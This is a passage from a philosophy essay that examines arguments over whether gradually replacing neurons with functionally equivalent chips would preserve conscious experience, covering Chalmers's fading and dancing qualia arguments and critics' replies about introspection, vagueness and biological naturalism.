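By 2023 Godfrey-Smith was putting more weight on large-scale electrical rhythms. He described an experiment in which fruit flies saw two objects flickering at different rates. The flies normally preferred the larger one. When experimenters activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller object more attractive, its flicker became locked in time to one of the brain's own rhythms. This links the rhythm to attention but doesn't show that the rhythm produces experience. Block had asked him why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on our experience if such rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith left the question unanswered.

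In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends *biological naturalism*, the idea that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He allows that life need not be based on carbon. He mainly argues against the claim that computation is enough for consciousness. In Alan Turing's standard sense, a computation is a sequence of steps for handling symbols, and only the order of the steps matters. A program is still the same program if each step takes a thousand years. Brains may depend on things this description leaves out, such as precise timing, continuous electric fields and freely diffusing transmitters. Digital computers can approximate many of these but generally can't reproduce them exactly. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, also need particular material properties.

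Whether Chalmers's argument applies to neuron replacement depends on why being alive matters. If it matters because living cells do things that chips can't, then Joe, the half-replaced patient, would not be Dave's functional isomorph, and the argument wouldn't apply to him. If it matters even when a chip does everything the cell did, the argument applies in full, and the biological naturalist has to explain how Joe could be so wrong about his headache. Seth's list of fields, timing and chemistry mostly supports the first position. The list also leaves room for artificial minds, since Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things.

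### How fine is fine enough?

All these arguments depend on how much detail an isomorph has to share with the original brain. Chalmers requires enough detail to determine the person's behavioural dispositions, but Godfrey-Smith points out that behaviour can also be described in more or less detail. Two people can both raise an arm, one a millimetre higher or a millisecond later. He thinks it makes no sense to ask how closely a "perfect" duplicate must match the brain's timing, because functional similarity is always a matter of degree.

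Demanding finer detail would not help Chalmers. If an isomorph had to match a neuron ion by ion, no chip would qualify, but hardly any other neuron would either. The principle of organizational invariance would then apply only to near-perfect physical copies of a brain, which almost everyone agrees would be conscious. Cao accepts that a very fine-grained functionalism leads towards what she calls a biologically chauvinistic theory of the mental.

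The finest details may not all matter. Cao quotes Mazviita Chirimuuta's observation that living systems keep working despite constant disturbances inside them, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. If the patterns that matter to experience are similarly stable, a chip could preserve them while getting many molecular details wrong.

Chalmers made a similar point about noise in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and repeated it to Godfrey-Smith at the 2023 talk. A neuron's response is never entirely reliable but varies within a range, so a chip whose response stays within that range does as well as the neuron can reliably do. Chalmers concludes that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for copying our cognitive capacities.

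Godfrey-Smith answers that comparing single operations misses what happens over time. A neuron's activity changes how it will respond next, so small differences accumulate. This is true, but differences would also accumulate between two runs of the same living brain if its noise differed. Divergence would therefore count against the chips only if the patient drifted into states that the original brain could never have reached, or would have reached only very rarely. That depends on how well the chips copy the way a neuron changes, and Godfrey-Smith grants that engineers can program changeability into a computer.

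Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, argue that an abstract table of states and transitions can't determine the right level of detail, because the same table is compatible with many levels. They want to find the level in the system's own dynamics, by intervening on its parts and seeing what changes. One candidate measure, effective information, rates a description by how well interventions at that level distinguish the states that follow. They offer this approach as a further constraint on organizational invariance rather than a rejection of it. But the level at which interventions are informative isn't necessarily the one that matters for experience, and they acknowledge that their criteria don't identify which structures matter for it.

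### What the conditional costs uploaders

Even if Cao is right that the laws of nature allow no silicon isomorph of a brain, Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance could still be true, because it is only a conditional. Cao describes her argument as compatible with the principle and says she is concerned only with whether different physical systems could have the brain's functional organization.

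This is a good defence of the principle, but it means the principle can't reassure anyone hoping to be uploaded. A real emulation would come from an imperfect scan and a simplified model, so it would only approximate the brain's organization, and a principle about exact isomorphs implies nothing about approximations. Someone could accept every premise of the fading qualia argument and still expect the first uploads to be zombies.

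The argument can be extended to some approximations. Suppose Joe's chips are slightly inaccurate, so that he speaks a few milliseconds late and occasionally picks a different word. He still attends to the game, reasons normally and complains of a throbbing headache. If he feels only a mild twinge, he is almost as wrong about his experience as an exact isomorph would be, and a delay of a few milliseconds does little to explain his error. The error is therefore still odd when the match is imperfect, although Godfrey-Smith is right that nothing strictly prevents experience from changing along with these small functional differences.

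The stretched argument gets weaker as the differences between the brain and its replacement grow. A model that leaves out learning, like the simulated fly's, or ignores glia differs from a brain by more than a few milliseconds of delay. A patient with such a replacement might think, remember and judge differently, in which case it would not be puzzling if their experience changed too. We can't say how close an upload must come to the original brain, because nobody has a measure of similarity between functional organizations that tracks similarity between experiences.

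Some people have given up on the replacement argument for reasons like these. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, writes that the idea used to be a key reason for caring about digital consciousness but no longer withstands scrutiny. Losing this argument would remove one reason to think uploads are conscious, but it wouldn't by itself be a reason to think they aren't.

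### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

The argument assumes that chips could be functionally equivalent to neurons and concludes that replacing neurons with such chips would preserve experience. Critics often call this circular, but the assumption doesn't already include the conclusion. Searle, for one, thinks a system could function the same way without having the same experience. Someone who thinks chips could never be functionally equivalent to neurons should object that the scenario is impossible, not that the argument is circular.

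Block has a better version of the charge. He grants that the replacement makes no difference to behaviour, but says that inferring that experience can't change either begs the question. Chalmers supports this inference by arguing that Joe's error would be implausible in someone with no functional pathology. As Mogensen reports, Block then asks why we should agree that Joe has no pathology, given that his introspection is misfiring completely. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as Dave's because the two are functional isomorphs. Block objects that this defines health in terms of functional organization, which is the point in dispute.

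I think this objection partly succeeds.

Joe is healthy by definition if "healthy" means "organized like Dave", but our evidence about people without chips still doesn't cover him. If "healthy" includes being right about one's own experience, then Joe is ill, and his mistake is less surprising. Chalmers can drop the word and say that Joe still has all the attention, memory and reasoning that Dave uses to judge his headache. Joe's error would then be strange, but not impossible. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a firmer account of how we know our own experience, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone found one. Godfrey-Smith more or less endorses Block's charge, but concedes that the replacement story would strongly challenge biological views if a chip could work exactly as a neuron does.

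### Chips that keep to their specification

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, take a different route to the conclusion that chips can't be conscious. They look at how manufacturers design and test processors. Their result is a no-go theorem, a formal proof that certain assumptions rule something out. Informally, the assumptions are:

- Testing and error correction exclude or suppress anything that would make a processor depart from its computational specification.
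- If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, then something changes that system's computational dynamics.
- AI systems run on such processors.

It follows that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems on today's processors can't be conscious, and neither could an upload running on the same hardware.

Consciousness is *dynamically relevant* if a conscious system changes over time differently from how a reference theory that leaves out consciousness would predict. Kleiner and Ludwig illustrate this with a theory of how a car moves. Adding a heavy load changes the car's path, so load is dynamically relevant to that theory, while the colour of the seats is not. They give a reason to think consciousness is like the load, though they don't claim to have established it. When a volunteer presses a button to report seeing something, we can learn about experience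 from the experiment only if the press can depend on whether the volunteer had the experience.

A functionalist can accept that and still reject the theorem's conclusion. If having an experience consists in carrying out a certain computation, then experience affects the button press, because a system that didn't carry out the computation would behave differently. This is true even if every transistor works as specified. The second assumption requires a conscious machine to deviate from its program if consciousness is dynamically relevant, and the functionalist would therefore deny that it must.

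The theorem is more useful to someone who thinks that experience makes neurons behave differently from how a theory without consciousness would predict. Engineers who copied a neuron's behaviour closely enough would copy those differences too. Dave's pain would help to cause his complaint about the headache, while a chip's specification would produce the same complaint in Joe without any pain. That would explain how Joe's reports could fail to match his feelings, but it needs evidence that experience affects neurons in this way, which Kleiner and Ludwig leave for further research.

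## Whether a person could fail to notice the change

Chalmers's case against fading qualia depends on the premise that rational, attentive people are broadly right about their own experience. If Joe feels only a twinge while he complains of a throbbing headache, he is a clear exception to that premise.

Chalmers presents the premise as something we know from observation, and he can't claim more for it. He accepts that qualia fade in some possible worlds, as the philosopher Adam Pautz pointed out (reported in Block 2023, *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*). If they never fade in ours, that is a contingent fact, and it would be strange to discover one by reflection alone. The strength of the premise therefore depends on the observations that support it.

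Introspective observations are less reliable than one might expect. If you ask a few friends whether they feel their shoes all day or only when they think about them, they may well disagree. Either their experiences differ enormously or some of them are wrong. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, considers introspection highly unreliable even about current experiences. But the feeling of shoes is at the margin of experience, whereas Joe is wrong about the headache he is complaining of. The closest precedents for such a large mistake come from neurology.

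### Patients who deny what they have lost

People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. The usual cause is a stroke or other injury that destroys the visual cortex on both sides of the brain. The eyes still work, and the pupils still shrink in bright light. A patient asked about the doctor's tie may confidently describe one that doesn't exist. Patients walk into furniture and blame poor light or a lost pair of glasses.

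Mogensen compares these patients with Joe in a case where the surgeons replace his visual neurons first. If chips can't support experience, Joe might then have no visual experience and still believe that he sees the game. Anton syndrome is a real condition, so Chalmers has to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness would be so much harder to accept.

Chalmers answers that the patients are not fully rational. When the mechanisms that form a person's beliefs are damaged, "anything goes", and the person could just as easily believe they are Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, doesn't invent excuses, and his beliefs follow sensibly from one another.

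Every bruised shin gives the patients a reason to doubt that they can see, and they show their irrationality by explaining each one away. Joe has no such evidence to explain away. He reads the scoreboard and catches a ball thrown into the crowd, because his visual processing works as well as Dave's. This supports Chalmers's claim that nothing is wrong with Joe's reasoning, but it also makes Joe's mistake easier to understand than the patients' mistake, because nothing in his dealings with the world could alert him to it. Chalmers would say that Joe's pink experience is itself better evidence than any scoreboard. The two sides disagree about whether having an experience always gives a person usable evidence about it.

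It is also unclear whether Anton patients are wrong about their experience. A patient who hallucinates a tie does have a visual experience of a tie and is wrong only about its cause. Block relies instead on anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which people paralysed on one side of the body deny the paralysis. When told to raise the paralysed arm, they fail to move it but say it is moving. Block cites work by Fotopoulou and colleagues suggesting that these patients probably aren't hallucinating the movement. If so, a patient may experience the arm as still while claiming it is moving.

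Block admits that in the videos he has watched, nobody asks the patients whether they are having the experience of moving the arm, as opposed to whether they are moving it. The patients are also irrational in Chalmers's sense. They don't know that one leg is paralysed, so they fall over when they try to walk. In both disorders, brain damage has changed how the person functions, so neither is a counterexample to organizational invariance. They count only against the general idea that nobody could be badly wrong about a present experience.

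### Whether Joe has anything wrong with him

Block thinks Chalmers begs the question by calling Joe healthy just because Joe functions as Dave does. Chalmers could instead list the conditions known to make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and point out that Joe has none of them. Block asks why Joe's own condition isn't on the list. The list is drawn from daily life, where nobody is half silicon, so it would omit Joe's condition even if that condition made introspection unreliable. He thinks we should find out how experience produces judgements and then see what could interrupt the process. Rationality mostly consists of reasoning, evaluating and deciding, all of which could work perfectly in someone whose thinking had lost contact with their experience.

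Block illustrates this with a theory he doesn't believe. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose hold that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. Chips have no microtubules, so Joe has many fewer than Dave. In every familiar case, people who described their experience correctly had working microtubules. Hameroff and Penrose can therefore expect Joe to describe his incorrectly. The familiar cases fit their theory as well as they fit Chalmers's premise.

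Block also imagines texting himself "Just ran out of milk". The text is good evidence that he used to have milk, but it would mislead him if the world had begun a fraction of a second ago with the text already on his phone. Such massive unreliability is unprecedented but not impossible. Chalmers uses almost the same fantasy for the opposite purpose when he says that unnoticed changes in experience deserve no more belief than a world created five minutes ago. The fantasy helps Chalmers more, because he only wants to show that Joe's error is improbable, and a world that has just begun is improbable too. The microtubule example is more useful to Block than the text message, because it gives a reason to expect the error.

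Michael Tye, who defends his own version of the replacement argument, says that if Robot felt nothing, its word "pain" would have to express a new concept, and he finds it puzzling that swapping neurons for chips could introduce one. Block doesn't find this puzzling, because he thinks our concepts of experiences may contain something like a sample of the experience, in which case Joe's concepts would contain different samples from Dave's. Joe might then be less mistaken than he seems, since his phrase "the usual red" could refer correctly to the pink he now sees. But Joe also claims to see many shades of red where his experience contains only one, and a change of sample wouldn't make that claim true.

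### Experience that never reaches a report

Victor Lamme's theory of local recurrence allows healthy people to have experiences without judging that they have them. Visual signals travel from the eye to the first visual area of the cortex, on to higher visual areas, and then back to the first. Lamme holds that this local feedback at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience. The information need not spread through the rest of the brain, so it may never become available for introspection or speech. Mogensen argues that theories like this undermine Chalmers's premise, because they suggest that even a healthy person can fail to detect an experience through introspection.

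However, a person with local, unreported experiences would have more experience than they can describe, whereas Joe describes more than he has. When he praises a vivid red that isn't there, he has a false belief about something at the centre of his attention, which is different from overlooking a faint patch of colour at the edge of vision. Someone can accept Lamme's theory without thinking that Joe's kind of error occurs.

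The theory still helps Block, who favours a similar view, because it suggests how the error could occur. If visual experience happens in one part of the brain and judgements about it happen in another, the experience can affect those judgements only through the signals sent between the two parts. A chip could then send the right signals without producing any experience.

### Schneider's chip test

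In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, Susan Schneider proposes using gradual replacement to test whether silicon can support consciousness before anyone replaces their whole brain with it. She gives two reasons it might not. Carbon and silicon differ so much chemically that the difference might matter to consciousness too. Brains also do a lot of clever work unconsciously, such as much of driving a familiar route, so a chip might do such work unconsciously as well.

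Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe the test. Doctors suppress activity in a small region of your brain and let a chip take over its work. You then introspect. If part of your experience has gone missing, you say so and the doctors stop. If everything seems as vivid as before, they move on to the next region. The chip passes if you reach a fully silicon brain without noticing any loss.

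Schneider requires each chip to be smaller than any region that a leading theory treats as the basis of consciousness, so that experience would change in manageable steps. One failure wouldn't show that silicon can't support consciousness, since the engineers might have wired the chip badly, but a long run of failures would suggest that it can't. She also considers "sham" chips, deliberately designed to signal to the rest of the brain that nothing is wrong, and thinks they would be difficult to make.

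Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that a chip that wasn't designed to deceive would do the same thing. They imagine, in a simplified picture, that the brain has an introspection module that sends queries to other regions and forms its judgements from the signals they return. Suppose a chip has replaced the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst, and engineers built it to send the signals that region would have sent. When the module queries the chip, it receives the usual signals, and you conclude that you still feel thirsty, whether or not the chip supports any feeling of thirst. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but any process that relies on signals from the replaced region has the same weakness. Replacing the module itself wouldn't help, because it might then be unclear whether you were introspecting at all.

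They call the general difficulty an *audience problem*. The test is for people who wouldn't believe a fully silicon person who said "I'm still conscious". To accept its result, they have to believe a patient who says this with one neuron left, and at every earlier stage back to the point where experience might have started to fade. If genuine introspection is never wrong, a silicon zombie isn't introspecting when it makes its claim, and we need to know whether the half-silicon patient is. If introspection can be wrong, we need to know whether the half-silicon patient is wrong. In *New Article (Yay!)*, a blog post about the paper, Schwitzgebel (2021) says that liberals about machine consciousness will probably think the test unnecessary or too strict, while sceptics won't think it strict enough.

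### What the patient's report is worth

The audience problem can be put as a calculation. Bayes's rule says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if experience fades) ÷ P(report if experience persists)

If the chips are exact functional replacements, the patient says whatever they would have said with their own neurons. If that is "nothing has changed", the probability of the report is 1 whether or not experience fades, so hearing it leaves the odds where they were. Someone who was 70 per cent confident that experience would fade remains 70 per cent confident: 0.7 × 1 ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7. Someone who started at 5 per cent stays at 5 per cent. Asking again after every one of 86 billion replacements makes no difference, because each answer multiplies the odds by 1.

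Schneider thinks silicon is bound to differ from neurons at a fine enough scale, so her chips would not be exact replacements and her patients could notice a change. Suppose a patient whose experience was fading would complain 20 per cent of the time, and a patient whose experience persisted would never complain. A report of no change would then lower the sceptic's confidence in fading from 70 per cent to 0.56 ÷ 0.86, or about 65 per cent. But a patient can complain only if the chips have changed how their brain functions. The test therefore detects functional faults, and it is evidence about experience only if faults and fading tend to occur together.

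Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test could still be useful for this more modest purpose. An upload made in one go might behave like the original but work quite differently inside, perhaps with none of the brain's feedback. Replacing the parts one at a time could expose such a difference, because each new part would have to work alongside the old ones.

Chalmers discusses running such an experiment on himself, using the switch described below. He says there is no point, because we already know that he will report no change, but adds that he would come out "even more convinced" and that the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. The calculation supports the first remark and contradicts the second. If we know in advance that he would give the same report whether or not his experience changed, hearing it should not make anyone, including him, more convinced.

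### Does the argument need the report?

Schwitzgebel objects that the fading qualia argument is meant for people who are undecided about whether Robot is conscious, so it can't assume that they trust what Robot says about its experience. Dave's reports are trustworthy and Robot's are in doubt, and the cases in which experience might be fading lie between them. We could extend either our trust in Dave or our doubt about Robot to these intermediate cases, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer one to the other. Chalmers would have to show that the intermediate patients report their experience reliably, and their normal functioning doesn't show this to someone who suspects that consciousness depends on what a brain is made of.

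This isn't decisive against Chalmers, because he doesn't need to treat Joe's report, which we can predict in advance, as evidence of what Joe feels. He argues that rational people who are so wrong about their experience are very rare or non-existent, so the odds of fading in the calculation are low even before Joe's report.

On this reading, Joe and Robot also differ in an important way, because the premise is about conscious beings. If Robot feels nothing, its false claims are no exception to the premise, and we can doubt everything it says without doubting that conscious people usually know what they feel. Joe is conscious, so he would be an exception. Doubt about Robot therefore doesn't extend to Joe and the other intermediate cases as easily as Schwitzgebel suggests.

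This leaves open why people are usually right about their experience. Experience and judgement may both depend on functional organization, or they may agree only because neurons produce both. Schwitzgebel says that someone who accepts the second explanation should expect Joe to be unreliable.

The first explanation is simpler because it needs only one kind of fact to settle both what people feel and what they judge, while the second has to add that the two happen to match in brains. Schwitzgebel accepts that treating Dave, Joe and Robot alike is in some ways more elegant, but replies that the argument is aimed at people who suspect that nature is inelegant here. So the argument should carry some weight with anyone who prefers simple laws and has no particular view about neurons, but little with anyone who already has independent grounds for thinking that the material matters. Schwitzgebel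 himself reaches a conclusion similar to Chalmers's by arguing that the universe probably contains many different intelligent species, and that if only a few were made of the right material, humans would be suspiciously lucky to be one of them.

### A prediction about depersonalization

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a theory they call biological idealism and try to use gradual neuron replacement as a test of it. The theory holds that experience is fundamental and that a conscious subject has to be a living system that produces and maintains itself. They predict that replacing neurons with functionally identical chips would cause "progressive depersonalization". The patient's thoughts would feel more and more mechanical or foreign until experience ended, while their behaviour stayed the same.

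They call the prediction falsifiable in principle, because a subject who was "behaviorally and self-reportedly unchanged" after complete replacement would count against their theory. But saying "I feel the same as ever" is behaviour. If the chips are functionally identical, the patient will say it whether or not the theory is true, so the theory itself predicts the result they count as evidence against it. If the patient instead complained of feeling foreign to themselves, the complaint would show that the chips weren't functionally identical. The theory may be right, but this experiment couldn't count for or against it. The theory has a further problem if the patient is meant to recognize the foreignness inwardly but say nothing, because that patient would be another version of Searle's trapped patient.

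Bekkers and Ciaunica offer artificial limbs as a partial analogy. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees have a vivid phantom limb, and one user in a study they cite described a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Unlike Joe, though, this user could tell researchers that something felt strange. A prosthetic arm also does far less than a natural arm, so it isn't surprising that it feels different. Bekkers and Ciaunica point out that prostheses work better, and produce more natural brain activity, when surgeons reroute living nerves to connect with them. They take this as evidence that biological tissue matters, but the surgery also restores some of the lost signals, so it is equally good evidence that function matters.

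### Dancing qualia

Chalmers's dancing qualia argument starts by supposing that Robot sees blue where Dave sees red. It lines up eleven systems from Dave to Robot, each with another tenth of the brain in silicon. Measure the difference in colour experience at each of the ten steps in just noticeable differences, the smallest that a person can detect. Together, the steps have to cover at least the whole distance D from red to blue:

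d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀ ≥ D

At least one step must therefore be D/10 or larger. If red and blue were 50 just noticeable differences apart, for example, some step would cover at least five. Chalmers makes the same point when he says that ten unnoticeable jumps can't get anyone from red to blue. So there must be two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their make-up but have noticeably different experiences.

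One of these systems, Dave, sees red, and the other, Bill, sees blue. The only physical difference between them is that Bill has a silicon circuit where Dave has a neural one. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in Dave's head as a backup. Dave's two circuits receive the same inputs, so they stay in corresponding states, and a switch controls which one affects the rest of his brain.

In Chalmers's thought experiment, Dave looks at a red apple on his desk. While his own neurons are in control, the backup does nothing. When someone flips the switch, the backup takes over. Dave now has the same working parts as Bill, plus an idle clump of neurons, so the apple should start to look blue to him. Flipping the switch back and forth would make his experience alternate between red and blue. But Dave's functional organization is the same as if nobody had touched the switch, so he doesn't start,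 exclaim or even lose his train of thought. Even if he were staring at the apple and waiting for a change, he would notice nothing.

Chalmers finds this harder to believe than Joe's mistake. He concludes that Dave and Bill must have the same experience, so Robot sees red too. The argument also works against absent qualia, where the switch would make Dave's experience jump between vivid and tepid.

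Chalmers adds that if experience depends on what the brain's mechanisms are made of, our qualia may be dancing already, because the molecules in our brains constantly change while the cells go on doing the same jobs. We assume our experience isn't flickering because we think we would notice, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia can no longer rely on that. Shanahan raises a related worry about self-knowledge against integrated information theory. But Chalmers goes too far when he says that function is the only principled place to draw a line. Someone who thinks experience requires living cells can draw the line there, and a neuron that swaps a few molecules is still a living cell.

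Schwitzgebel makes the same objection to dancing qualia as to fading qualia. A person with excellent eyes who looks at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green will judge that the tree is green, because they receive the same light a green tree would send. The backup circuit misleads introspection in the same way, by passing on the signals that normally accompany red. If what we experience instead depends on what the introspection module itself represents, the surgeons would have to install a backup for the module, and after the switch Dave would have no concept or memory that could register the difference. Schwitzgebel compares this to seeing one shade of maroon, blinking, and seeing a very slightly different one, a change our colour memory is too coarse to catch. The change from red to blue is far larger, but Dave would miss it for a similar reason.

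He also mentions, but doesn't pursue, the quibble that a brain with a switch and two parallel circuits is organized differently from a brain with one circuit. If experience depends on the whole system, installing the backup circuit might already have changed the experience.

### What the switch cannot test

Speed is one of several gaps Chalmers lists in the argument. A circuit that runs a thousand times too slowly can't take over from a neural circuit in a working brain, so surgeons can't use the switch to compare a brain with a much slower or faster isomorph. They could use a version of the isomorph running at normal speed, and its experience would then have to match Dave's. The original isomorph's experience could then differ only if changing the speed alone changed it, which Chalmers thinks would be arbitrary. This is a practical question for uploads, which might well run at a different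 speed from a brain.

Chalmers's switch also can't test whether experience depends on a person's history, because no switch can change where Dave was born. Chalmers raises the possibility that someone born in the southern hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the north sees red. He dismisses it because the distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the person's physical structure. Bekkers and Ciaunica, however, believe something similar. They say that nothing can be a subject unless it built itself up from simpler beginnings and struggled to stay alive along the way. The switch can't refute them, although Chalmers says that the series in the fading qualia argument can include differences in history.

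The argument also doesn't rule out very small inversions. If Dave saw dark red and Robot saw a slightly darker red, ten replacements could lead from one to the other, each changing the colour too little to notice. Larger steps would help, but if the switch replaced half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who couldn't be expected to notice a change. Chalmers thinks replacing 20 or 25 per cent might be safe. His better answer is that colour experience probably depends mostly on a small part of the visual cortex. Surgeons could replace all of that part in one step while leaving most of the brain alone, and Dave ought then to notice even a mild inversion.

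Finally, colours might change at the edge of Dave's vision, where he isn't attending. Chalmers replies that experience would then depend on organization at the centre of attention and on something else outside it. An inverted green at the edge would presumably have to turn back to red whenever Dave looked at it. Chalmers can't rule out small or unattended inversions, but it is hard to see why the laws of nature would permit only those.

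### Change blindness and the stronger argument

Psychologists have found that people miss surprisingly large changes in what they see. In one well-known kind of experiment, researchers use a brief interruption to replace the stranger someone is talking to with a different one, and many people carry on talking without noticing. These experiments weaken the argument that the switch in Dave's head is absurd because nobody could miss so obvious a change.

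Change blindness experiments don't show that dancing qualia are possible. Some of the people who miss a change never attended to the feature that changed, and anyone can find the difference once they know what to look for. Dave wouldn't find it even if he attended to the apple's colour as closely as he could and was told exactly when the switch would flip. It is also unclear whether people in these experiments fail to notice a change in their experience. They may never have experienced the missing detail, or they may have experienced it but kept no memory to compare with what came next.

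Chalmers originally preferred the dancing qualia argument because the change would be immediate and striking. According to Mogensen, he had come to prefer the fading qualia argument by 2010, but Mogensen doesn't give the reason. There is at least one good reason to agree with the later Chalmers. Someone who had always seen blue when looking at apples would call the colour "red", just as Dave does, and wouldn't be making a mistake. Dave's mistake after the switch is in comparing his experience with the one he had a moment ago. That comparison depends on memory, which change blindness gives us grounds to distrust. Joe's mistake doesn't depend on memory, because he is wrong about how much his head hurts now.

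## Vague boundaries and sudden loss

Chalmers allows for two ways Dave's experience could disappear on the way to Robot. It could fade over many steps or vanish at one. Neither option covers a patient for whom there is no definite answer to whether he has any experience. Mogensen bases a reply to the fading qualia argument on such patients. Other critics argue that sudden loss would be less strange than Chalmers thinks.

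### The heap

A million grains of sand make a heap. If you take one grain away from a heap, you still have a heap. Applying this rule enough times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. This is the *sorites paradox*. Each step seems plausible but the conclusion is absurd, and philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with the argument.

The inductive version of the replacement argument, in which no single chip can make a conscious person unconscious, has the same form as the sorites argument about sand. Some critics say the fading qualia argument has this flaw too. Chalmers replies that sorites arguments get their force from ignoring the continuum between apparent opposites, such as heaps and non-heaps. He accepts that there could be a continuum between Dave and Robot, and objects only to how wrong Joe would be about his own experience. Mogensen agrees that the fading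 qualia argument is different from a sorites argument.

So the charge fails as it stands, but Chalmers considers only one kind of continuum. His intermediate patients all definitely have experiences, which get duller as chips replace their neurons. The piles between a heap and a single grain, by contrast, include borderline cases. We can't definitely say whether a pile of thirty grains is a heap.

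### Neither conscious nor unconscious

Mogensen argues on behalf of someone who thinks experience is a kind of brain activity, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. This person can point to evidence that conscious experience involves activity across much of the brain, in which distant groups of neurons synchronize and jointly represent a single coherent scene. (The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whose work Mogensen cites for this, doesn't himself think that consciousness requires neurons.) The reply then goes as follows:

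1. Dave's experience of the basketball game is one brain-wide pattern of activity, and any different experience would be a different brain-wide pattern.
2. Replacing neurons with chips never turns the pattern into a different one, because the chips do whatever the neurons did.
3. "Brain activity" is a vague term. Halfway along, it is indeterminate whether a pattern running through both neurons and chips is still brain activity.
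4. It is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and determinate that he has no other experience.
5. It is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has any experience at all.

Mogensen compares Joe to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time, while keeping its shape. Partway through, there is no definite answer to whether the pedestal holds a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it definitely doesn't hold a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, there is no definite answer to whether Joe has Dave's bright reds and throbbing headache, but he definitely doesn't have tepid pinks and a mild twinge.

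"Indeterminate" here means neither true nor false, rather than unknown. On one common theory, vague words produce such sentences, which are called *truth-value gaps*. Suppose we could acceptably make "heap" precise by setting the smallest heap at any number from 11 to 50 grains. That gives forty possible precise meanings. "A hundred grains make a heap" is true on all forty, so it is true. "Five grains make a heap" is true on none of them, so it is false. "Thirty grains make a heap" is true on the twenty meanings that set the minimum at 30 or lower and false on the other twenty, so it is neither true nor false.

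Some philosophers also think that truth comes in degrees. In this example, a sentence's *degree of truth* is the share of acceptable meanings on which it is true. "Thirty grains make a heap" is true to degree 20/40, and "twenty-nine grains make a heap" to degree 19/40. Mogensen suggests that "this patient has Dave's experience" likewise gets slightly less true with each chip.

If this is right, experience doesn't vanish at any particular step. It is never true of two neighbours in the series that one has Dave's experience and the next doesn't, just as "thirty grains make a heap but twenty-nine don't" is true on only one of the forty meanings. Experience also doesn't fade in the way the argument requires, because nobody in the series has a dim version of it. And no patient is both definitely conscious and badly wrong about what they feel. Joe will still insist, mistakenly, that he is definitely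 conscious. But the premise about introspection is a generalization about conscious beings, and nobody has observed how accurate a borderline conscious patient's judgements would be, because there are no agreed cases of borderline consciousness.

According to the theory of vagueness, "Some number of grains makes a heap, although one fewer doesn't" is true because it is true on all forty meanings. Awkwardly, no particular number can be the one. In the same way, it is true that experience disappears at some step, although it doesn't disappear at any particular step. Mogensen uses an example about handwriting to give a separate answer to readers who find this suspicious.

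A more basic worry is that Joe's pain doesn't seem to be vague in the way the statue is. Once we know how much of the statue is gold, we have nothing left to find out, and we can choose whether to still call it a bronze. But whether Joe's head hurts doesn't seem to be up to us, or to depend on how loosely we use the word "brain". A physicalist can reply that if pain just is brain activity, there is nothing further to find out about Joe's pain either.

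A dualist who thinks a basic law of nature connects brains with experience can't give that reply. The law would need either an exact threshold, which is the arbitrary jump Chalmers objects to, or a vague term such as "brain activity", and physicists have never found a fundamental law with one.

### Replacing only the visual neurons

This reply runs into a problem if the surgeons replace Joe's visual neurons first. If he still heard the crowd and felt his headache but saw nothing, he would be definitely conscious but wrong in claiming to see the game, and the fading qualia argument would work as before.

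Mogensen avoids this result by relying on *neural holism*, the view that the neurons that encode Joe's headache, for example, produce it only as part of a brain-wide pattern of the right kind. If the whole pattern of neurons and chips still counts as brain activity, Joe has Dave's entire experience, including the vivid reds. If it doesn't count, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether it counts, it is indeterminate whether he has any of the experience. None of these outcomes leaves Joe hearing the game without seeing it.

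This might seem to conflict with the fact that people who go blind from damage to the visual cortex can still hear and feel pain. Mogensen replies that their remaining neurons form a complete pattern that lacks visual information. Joe's pattern includes visual information, but part of it is silicon.

The distinction is consistent, but it leads to strange predictions. Suppose a stroke destroys a patient's visual cortex, but the patient still definitely gets headaches. Doctors then install a silicon visual cortex that does everything the old one did. If the implant is large enough to make it unclear whether the whole pattern is brain activity, it also becomes unclear whether the patient gets headaches, and removing the implant would make it definite again that they do. If the implant is too small for that, the patient sees in full colour, with silicon doing the visual processing. Someone who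 started out believing that silicon can't support experience may not welcome either result.

Neural holism follows from *phenomenal holism* if experiences are patterns of brain activity. Phenomenal holism is the view that a person's total experience at a moment is more basic than its parts, and that the sight of the jerseys, the noise and the headache are conscious only as parts of it. Its defenders say this explains why the things we experience at one time belong to a single experience. It also gets some support from global workspace theories, which link consciousness to information available throughout the brain. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with caveats, so he can't easily object to this step.

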